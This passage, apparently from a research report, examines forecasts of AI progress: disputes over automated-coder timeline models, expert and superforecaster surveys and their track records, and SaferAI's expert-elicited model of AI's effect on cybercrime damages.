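Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He accepted some of it, dropped one of the arguments for accelerating growth, and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. An updated version used a range instead of a fixed 10%. He still disagreed about method, and the later model puts even more weight on acceleration than the old one, which AXRP reports gave 45% to an accelerating trend, 45% to an exponential trend and 10% to a slowing one.

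His defence is that the belief in eventual acceleration rests on the argument about infinite horizons and hardly depends on past data. The argument is a reasonable case for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't provide the date that the model is meant to estimate. A reader of the December model objected that the argument concerns how time horizon relates to capability, so it could be true without AI becoming able to automate research any sooner. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder.

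### The revision of three to five years

The December model's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, was much later than its predecessor's. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it was exponential, while the new one gave December 2031.

AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year difference from the earlier of those dates to a smaller modeled effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns, so doubling research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, and a bug exaggerated AI's help in the intermediate period. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did including the computing power that experiments need. New parameter estimates added only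 about one more year.

Most of the revision came from changes to the model's structure, which no parameter range would have covered. In his personal forecast of 2030 for the old milestone, Lifland had added more than a year to the model's output in case the model contained unknown mistakes. For the same reason, a simulation's range is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Can past uplift rule out slow growth?

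Forecasters have few outcomes to check such models against. In their RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. They want independent groups to stress-test influential models and compare the models' predictions with events. Kwa wanted to test his own model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

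Kwa argued in a discussion with Lifland that this absence is informative. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve has to pass through today's uplift and reach 100% at Automated Coder. If Automated Coder is more than 20 years away, the curve must be nearly flat, so AI must have helped almost as much a year ago as it does now. If AI helped much less a year ago, the curve is steep and the slowest forecasts are wrong.

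Kwa supposed that uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, which means that AI did 37.5% of the work (1 − 1/1.6), and that AI did at most 20% a year earlier. If AI's share of the work, f, follows an S-shaped curve, ln(f/(1 − f)) rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Starting from 20%, this value rose by 0.88 in a year, from −1.39 to −0.51. It must reach 2.94 for AI to do 95% of the work, which would take just under four more years at the same pace. Allowing for a slowdown in the growth of computing power, Kwa concluded that full automation of coding should come before about 2045, which would exclude 2049.

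The conclusion is only as good as the uplift estimate. The following dates assume 20% automation at the start of 2025 and no slowdown:

| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Date of 95% automation |
|---|---|
| 1.33 | About 2040 |
| 1.6 | Late 2029 |
| 1.8 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2 | Early 2028 |

The first and last rows are the ends of Kwa's range. If progress slowed to a third of its pace in 2030, the first row would move to about 2060, so the argument rules out nothing at the low end of that range. Lifland objected in much the same way that there was too little evidence about present uplift or its trend.

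The evidence had improved somewhat by mid-2026. AI Futures Project cites a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, while Kwa put researcher uplift at Anthropic at about 2.5. Measured over the longer period since the start of 2025, these estimates give dates between 2028 and 2031, or late 2033 if the slowdown is included. This argument now makes a date of 2049 look unlikely, but it still assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, which cannot be tested with data from the first half of the curve.

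### The case for each kind of model

AI Futures Project argues that a detailed model makes its authors' reasoning explicit, so that anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the result changes. Detail also allows the AI Futures Model to estimate how a limit on computing power would affect progress, and what happens after AI takes over research, when superhuman taste might speed up progress further. Kwa's model does not cover that later period.

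However, an author who sets 33 parameters has many chances to make a mistake or fit the past too closely, and readers will find the mistakes hard to spot. Kwa wanted a model that people could understand. Its results are similar to the complex model's, and he takes this as a sign that the complex model's conclusions also hold in a simpler one. He also considers time horizon too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. For example, it's unclear how much feedback from a manager an AI with a three-year horizon would need.

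The simple model's range is narrower partly because Kwa assumes a fixed relationship between effective compute and automation, so his simulations leave out the possibility that it will change. Lifland thought the model was far too confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. The simple model seems better for identifying which measurements matter, but neither model's range is wide enough by itself for a planner who needs to know how wrong the date could be.

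### What happened in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed the December revision. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had stayed on the faster time-horizon trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster trend did not settle the argument about the shape of growth, because it might have come from companies rapidly expanding one kind of training at a pace they could not sustain, as Kokotajlo had written in December.

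By the middle of the year, AI Futures Project accepted that time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. It added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. The simplest uplift model has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's values are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. With these values, uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts Automated Coder in spring 2028.

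This version is much less sensitive to guesses about the distant end of the trend. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Present uplift matters more. The wait is 13 months if uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and 44 months if it is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The doubling time is also uncertain. It draws on two Anthropic surveys, one of which covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool, and Kokotajlo lengthened the result out of deference to colleagues.

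All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They say they tried to choose them without looking at the results, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his values for it.

In spring, the group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the original scenario, *AI 2027*, and by mid-year 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. *AI 2027* was less accurate about how much AI would speed up software progress. It predicted a factor of 1.5 by early 2026, whereas Lifland's median estimate in December 2025 was 1.1.

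Kwa's model may have erred in the other direction, with assumptions that were too conservative for at least one leading company. At the midpoints of its ranges, the model predicts an uplift of about 1.9 by July 2026, but Kwa later estimated 2.5 for Anthropic. The model also predicts that by October overall progress would be about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, or 1.4 times with the most favourable values. METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of roughly 1.33 to 2, and the low end of that range would fit the model.

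AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should normally reduce the uncertainty, though it could grow if the evidence pointed to later dates. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had not converged. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning", and Kokotajlo said they should discuss it more. They use the same model and see the same data, so the gap between their forecasts comes largely from parameters that the data have not yet determined.

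## What forecasters expect from a test result, and how past forecasts fared

Asking people how their estimates would change if an AI system achieved a particular test result can help show which new data would bring forecasters like Kokotajlo and Lifland closer together. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, tried this in a pilot survey about accelerating AI progress. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

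### The chance of a threefold acceleration

The survey's main question was whether effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require the pace of progress to triple. No single benchmark can compare very weak models with very strong ones, so the survey used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge when two models had the same economic value.

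The survey's condition of a tripling is demanding. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow 729-fold a year to meet that condition, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's doubling. If computing power still tripled each year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 243-fold gain, equal to five years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. Davidson's danger threshold is a tripling of software progress alone, so a company could pass it long before meeting the survey's condition.

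The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups doubted that growth in computing power would speed up much, and thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues list this "8–20% chance" as evidence for acceleration, but the two numbers are medians from two small groups, not the ends of an uncertainty range. METR warns that some of its averages are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The eight experts were not a random sample of some larger group. If they had been, a 93% confidence interval for that group's median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The experts' written reasons also suggest that some participants understood the definitions differently.

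### How much a test result would change

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an event would be if something else, called the indicator, happened first. Comparing it with the same person's ordinary forecast shows how much the indicator would change that person's estimate. The survey asked about three results that AI might achieve by 2027. The table also gives the change in the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

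| Hypothetical result | Experts | Change in odds | Superforecasters | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | | 8% | |
| AI beats researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | × 1.03 | 18% | × 2.5 |
| AI exceeds human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks | Little change | About × 1 | Little change | About × 1 |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | More than × 4 | Some far more sceptical | |

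The month-long projects result would change the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of a threefold acceleration by ten percentage points and the experts' by half a point. Someone with the superforecasters' median views would consider this result 2.5 times as likely if a threefold acceleration were coming as if it were not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" in this scenario, but that describes only the superforecasters, as the experts were already at 20%.

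If a regulator would act at a 15% chance of acceleration, the projects would be a useful indicator based on the superforecasters' forecasts but useless based on the experts', which would already be high enough for the regulator to act.

If AI succeeded at the projects, the gap between the groups would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that the projects would settle most of the disagreement, but this holds only for success. If both groups gave success a 30% chance (an illustrative figure) and AI failed, the superforecasters would have to lower their estimate to about 4% to be consistent with their other answers. The experts would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow to 16 points. By April 2026 AI had made some progress toward such projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a result in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, about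 a quarter of a working month.

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, moved hardly anyone, partly because many participants expected AI to master it by 2027 anyway. The reason an expected result tells people so little is arithmetical. A forecaster's present estimate has to be an average of what they would think after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each is:

P(acceleration) = P(success) × P(acceleration if success) + P(failure) × P(acceleration if failure)

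The estimate after success therefore can't exceed P(acceleration) / P(success). If someone is 90% sure that AI will succeed and gives acceleration an 8% chance, success can raise the estimate for acceleration to 8.9% at most. For an expert who is equally sure of success but gives acceleration a 20% chance, the limit is 22.2%. Failure could lower either estimate to zero, so a test that everyone expects AI to pass is informative mainly when AI fails.

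Participants' expectations don't fully explain this. One participant put the chance of reaching the required RE-Bench score at "at least 50%", and an expert who gave it a 50% chance could in principle still have doubled the estimate to 40%. Participants also had reasons to discount the benchmark. One pointed out that the tasks are few and fixed, so some training to the test is likely even if nobody intends it. Another thought that speeding up AI research takes novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench hardly measures.

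To the experts, the expert panel's verdict looks like a far better indicator, because it would multiply their odds of acceleration by more than four. But the verdict is close to the event it is supposed to predict, so by the time specialists agree that AI can replace researchers, a company may have very little lead time left.

### The gap on extreme outcomes

The two groups disagreed much more about what rapid progress would do to society. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%.

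Very little of this comes from disagreement about speed. A superforecaster who gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance and one of these events a 0.5% chance can't think the event more than 6.25% likely after an acceleration, because 8% of 6.25% is 0.5%. If that person agreed with the experts that acceleration has a 20% chance, their forecast for the event would rise to 1.25% at most.

METR and FRI also asked people to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast. Both groups of respondents raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed small. If each group tripled its odds, for instance, 0.5% would become 1.5% and 18% would become 40%, and the gap in percentage points would more than double.

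The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. This disagreement is about the link between capability and harm, which tests of research skill don't measure. People could agree on how fast AI is improving and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of 30 or more.

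### The 2022 tournament

Nobody can score the pilot's forecasts yet, but an older project by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has begun to produce results. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent June to October 2022 forecasting risks to humanity, working in teams and trying to persuade one another. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

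Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
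| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of an outcome above its upper end, and an 80% range leaves a 10% chance. If the figures in the table are the chances of progress at least that fast, one of the four outcomes was above the superforecasters' 90% range and three were above their 80% range. The domain experts' 90% range would have contained all four outcomes, and their 80% range would have contained three. The superforecasters' record is poor and the experts' is fair, although even the experts missed in the same direction every time.

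Four questions are a small sample, and these four are closely related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a one-in-32,000 chance of the combined outcome. But a single mistaken belief, that language models would improve slowly, is enough to make all four forecasts inaccurate, so they are more like one large error than four separate ones.

The forecasters greatly overestimated green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the domain experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

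Forecasts of AI progress had mixed results in other contests. Sarma and colleagues describe one that ran from 2021 to 2023, in which the first results on the MATH benchmark fell in "the far right tail" of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated the results. But Open Philanthropy found no evidence of bias in either direction when it pooled the AI questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

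### Forecasts of model parameters

The tournament also asked about spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms, which, unlike benchmark scores, go directly into most timeline models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with FRI, compares the answers with the ranges Epoch AI used in its own timeline model.

| Parameter | Superforecasters, 90% range | Experts, 90% range | Epoch AI, 80% range |
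|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.23 to 1.58 times | 1.41 to 1.70 times | 1.62 to 4.47 times |

The superforecasters' ranges don't overlap with Epoch's, and the experts' overlap only slightly, on efficiency. That overlap disappears if we use the other range Hadshar gives for Epoch's efficiency estimate, 2.2 to 5.6 times. The forecasters' 90% ranges are much narrower than Epoch's 80% ranges, though a 90% range should normally be wider. The forecasters' ranges may understate how unsure individuals were, because Hadshar inferred them from the median low and median high forecasts. Epoch's ranges are extrapolations from past trends, not observed outcomes, and they use research that came out after the tournament closed.

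The superforecasters underestimated spending on AI training. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. If spending had grown at Epoch's rates from its 2023 estimate of $61 million, the largest run of 2024 would have cost $82 million to $117 million, two to three times the forecast. The forecasters' reasons were that known training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets.

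They did no better on hardware. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Epoch's 2023 estimate of how much computation a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Some participants used old data and predicted future prices higher than existing ones. Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 2020, Cotra forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, more than ten times Epoch's 2023 estimate for the largest run so far.

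The miss on algorithmic efficiency is harder to judge. Forecasters in the tournament estimated how much less computing power it would take to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 system. That measure had improved 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.72 a year. Continuing the trend would have given an answer just above the experts' range and close to the bottom of Epoch's. Much of the disagreement with Epoch therefore comes from the choice of measure. The rest comes from forecasters who expected a slowdown, some because they thought such rapid gains "usually revert to the mean".

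Epoch's model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' values for spending and efficiency, and to 2065 with the superforecasters' values. Growth in spending had the largest effect.

The forecasters' parameters also didn't match their own conclusions. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly, they said 3.75%. They probably rejected other parts of the model. Still, asking the same people for parameters and for the final answer could give results 14 times apart. The direct answers were also inconsistent, because both groups gave a lower chance for the later date. The superforecasters said 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the experts said 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

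### Newer surveys

Two more recent surveys test whether forecasters have caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and reports its results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a separate survey about 2025.

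| Forecast | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, late 2025: hard programming problems solved by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| 2025 survey: RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 2025 survey: SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
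| 2025 survey: Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 survey: OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

A model beat the LEAP experts' five-year forecast within weeks. But the test set had only 15 problems, and the model solved five of them, which is compatible with a true success rate between 15% and 58%. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. The panelists also disagreed considerably, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a success rate of at least 60% by 2030.

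The task-length forecast was more clearly an underestimate. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling about every seven months. With Lifland's estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, the December figure would have been about 5.5 hours.

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did much better. Two of their benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high, though their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. A typical expert panel might not do as well. Most respondents had found the survey through posts on X and a newsletter from the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also had to forecast only one year ahead.

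In the same survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models during 2025, which is the closest example in this record to a forecast of a capability threshold. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the criteria for all three. The forecasters were furthest off on weapons, where they doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help.

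Superforecasters are also no longer clearly the more sceptical group. In spring 2026 their median date for AI that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. FRI had also asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap halved. The scale doesn't separate good effects from bad ones, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the superforecasters have changed their minds about catastrophe.

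### From short questions to catastrophes

Forecasters' accuracy about 2024 has so far given little guidance on whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. In the tournament, FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk, none of them statistically significant. One likely reason is that participants differed little in accuracy, with the most and least accurate groups only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Epoch AI found much the same in the 2025 survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

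Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and a rule that never predicts such events makes no errors until one occurs.

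The record gives reasons both to raise and to lower the pilot's 8% and 20%. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, superforecasters more so, which favours raising both numbers. But a threefold acceleration would be a break in the trend, and forecasters have done worse than a rule that assumes no breaks, which favours lowering them. METR's October 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled favours raising them, although its baseline is different and a tripling would have to last two years. A figure above 8% seems right, but the evidence can't support a more exact correction.

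There is hardly any evidence for correcting forecasts of the extreme outcomes. Suppose the experts' 18% and the superforecasters' 0.5% seem equally likely to be the right probability for one of these events. If the event doesn't happen, the chance that the experts were right falls only from 50% to 45%. If it does happen, that chance rises to 97%, but too late to serve as a warning.

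## Expert estimates in a model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Forecasters disagree most about the link between AI capability and harm. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to spell out that link for cybercrime. With outside specialists, it built nine models in which experts estimate how AI changes each part of an attack, and a computer converts their estimates into dollars of damage a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method.

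### Scenarios and attack steps

The first step is to choose scenarios. The team's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations. The team removed the rare, implausible and repetitive ones and kept nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Experts find narrow scenarios easier to judge, but these nine don't cover all cybercrime, and a company deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know about all of it.

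In the second step, the team calculates each scenario's expected harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success, and the harm per success. The usual formula combines the first two into the number of attempts. Separating them distinguishes AI that attracts new criminals from AI that leads existing ones to attack more often. The team also splits the probability of success into the stages of an attack, using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the team multiplies the probabilities for each stage.

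Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. Without AI, the gang's chances of success at the five main technical stages are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, so about 11% of attempts get through all five. If AI added ten percentage points at each stage, that share would roughly double, to 23%. AI could raise the success rate at most about ninefold, because a probability can't exceed 100%, but this limit doesn't apply to the number of gangs or attempts.

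### The baseline without AI

For the third step, the team estimated every factor as it would be if criminals had no useful AI. To estimate the number of gangs, it assumed that eight ransomware services had about 700 partners, who carry out the attacks. It assumed that about 200 of these were organised gangs and that 40% of the gangs targeted companies of the right size. It then multiplied by a further 40% and by 29% to keep only those that used the scenario's methods. That left about nine gangs, which the team rounded to 10. Changing three of the fractions together gave a 90% range of 1 to 40.

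This wide range still leaves out uncertainty about the number of partners. Both ends assume 700, although the team's own sources suggest that about 80 ransomware services were active. If each of the 72 services not counted had just five partners, the total would be about 50% higher. The most likely value for attempts per gang is 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500, but the team had calculated that a gang could realistically manage only about 150.

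One specialist reviewed each baseline. To see whether reviewers would notice errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who spots only half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight.

### From benchmark scores to parameters

The fourth step is to choose indicators. From more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers picked two that AI had not yet mastered and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws, which the researchers ranked with the help of a language model.

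The experts imagine an AI system that can do every task up to a given difficulty and usually fails at anything harder. They estimate each parameter at five difficulty levels, which gives a curve relating test scores to that parameter's value. This is attractive for an early-warning model because analysts can use the curves to turn later test scores into risk estimates without consulting the experts again.

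Real AI systems can fail easier tasks while solving harder ones, so the team needed a rule for placing them on the curve. The best system in the BountyBench results it used had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The system also had three tries at each task, whereas Murray and colleagues define being able to do a task as succeeding more than nine times in ten.

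The human experts had judged only five of the tasks, so the team moved down to the nearest of those. The task it chose ranks 13th in the paper's explanation but 16th in its list. If the list is right, the team should have used the task ranked 3rd, and its estimate for 2025's AI is based on too high a level. On Cybench, rounding down led the team to use too low a level. It judged that AI could do a puzzle that took the fastest people 45 minutes, but the nearest easier one the human experts had judged took 11 minutes.

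The benchmarks also omit some relevant skills. Neither tests persuasion, yet of the nine scenarios, the one based on fraudulent emails shows the largest effect from 2025's AI. In the ransomware scenario, many experts found it hard to infer from technical tasks whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

### How the experts gave their ranges

The fifth step is to estimate AI's effect. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to judge ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and to make all 50 sets of estimates twice.

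The study used the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, adds a conversation. The experts first study the question and answer alone. They then discuss their reasons, in this case at an online workshop led by superforecasters, and make a second estimate in private. The analysts combine these second estimates. The discussion can expose misunderstandings, and because the second estimate is private, nobody has to agree with the group.

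Each question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. In the IDEA format, experts choose their own range and state their confidence in it, and the analyst then adjusts its width to 90% confidence. For example, an expert might answer 20 to 60 with 70% confidence. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 90% range is about 8 to 72.

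The format can't show whether the 70% is justified. Roger Cooke developed a method that also asks experts questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to those who score well. Studies in other fields that used such questions have repeatedly found that many experts' ranges miss the true value far more often than the experts expect. Even ten questions can expose the most overconfident experts. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time has about a 74% chance of capturing at least nine of the ten answers, compared with 1% for someone whose ranges contain it only half the time.

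SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally. It also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so experts varied widely in how much they did this. This check is a poor substitute for testing experts on questions with known answers because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the whole group may be far from the truth.

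Weighting experts by test scores does not always change the result much. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) revisits a study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the score-weighted median was close to the equally weighted median. Good scores on known facts would also be only indirect evidence that an expert can judge the effects of AI that does not exist yet.

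### Following one estimate through the model

In the workshop, some experts doubted that AI would lead to many new ransomware gangs, because a newcomer also needs money, contacts and a reputation that victims take seriously. Others expected new groups to manage without these, or existing gangs to turn to smaller companies.

Lorenz and Fritz report that in the first round, the panel's average best guess was 22 gangs if AI could do only the easiest of the five tasks and 52 if it could do the hardest, both well above the baseline of 10. It seems unlikely that AI limited to the easiest task would double the number of gangs, so some experts probably thought the baseline was too low. In that case, the effect of better AI on the average is closer to a factor of 2.4 (52/22) than 5.2 (52/10). By the second round, the median for the most capable AI was 30 gangs, three times the baseline.

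Tripling the number of gangs triples the total harm if nothing else changes. The experts' median for attempts per gang also doubled, from 200 to 400, so there would be six times as many attacks. If AI also added ten points at each technical stage, as in the earlier example, and the average ransom rose from $550,000 to $750,000, the panel's first-round median, total ransom payments would be about 17 times as high. This figure is an illustration rather than the model's estimate, because it comes from multiplying medians.

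In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the full ranges. The team arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Setting the two benchmark scores selects the experts' answers for that level of AI. Each run then draws every factor from one randomly chosen expert's ranges.

Taking all the values from one expert at a time preserves that expert's overall optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change nothing and another thinks it will quadruple two of the factors. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a total of either 1 or 16 times the baseline, with an average of 8.5. Mixing their answers would give an average of 6.25 and hide how much they disagree.

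The simulation treats each best guess as the most likely value, which can be well below the average. The best guess for the baseline number of gangs is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. The average is about 18, because the number could be much higher than 10 but not much lower.

### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with 2025's AI than without AI, and higher still with AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks. The estimates for 2025 predate Claude Mythos Preview and later models, so they probably understate what attackers could do with today's AI.

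In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state agency, 2025's AI seemed to reduce harm. The estimates for these scenarios came from language models simulating experts, and the reason given was that unreliable tools would hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the decrease to the ranges of the estimates. Suppose a simulated expert's estimate of the most likely number of gangs rises from 10 to 12 with AI, with a range of 8 to 16. The average falls from 18 to 12, so the model shows a drop of a third even though the most likely number rose. The same effect could be hiding part of the increase in other scenarios.

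In the scenario with human experts, the average total harm is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high results must be raising it. A single expert's estimates could produce those results. If eight experts expected no change and the ninth expected a hundredfold increase, the average would be 12 times the baseline. Repeating the calculation leaving out each expert in turn would show whether this happened.

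The team divided each increase among the four main factors, using the logarithm of each factor's change. In the example with a 17-fold increase, the number of gangs accounts for 39%, the success rate for 26%, attempts per gang for 24% and ransom size for 11%. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, though attempts per attacker never ranked first.

The factors also contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so measuring only one of them better would not narrow the range much. But that finding comes mostly from simulated experts. The human experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. Those numbers, which unlike probabilities have no fixed upper limit, therefore seem the best quantities to study first.

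The baseline is very uncertain even without AI. If the ranges for gangs and attempts are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the number of attacks a year spans about a factor of 60. Much of this uncertainty cancels out in a comparison, since AI that triples the number of gangs does so whether there were 3 or 30. A threshold set as a multiple of the baseline is therefore easier to defend than one set in dollars. Murray and colleagues recommend using the results only for comparisons, not for decisions that depend on exact numbers.

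### Panels of language models

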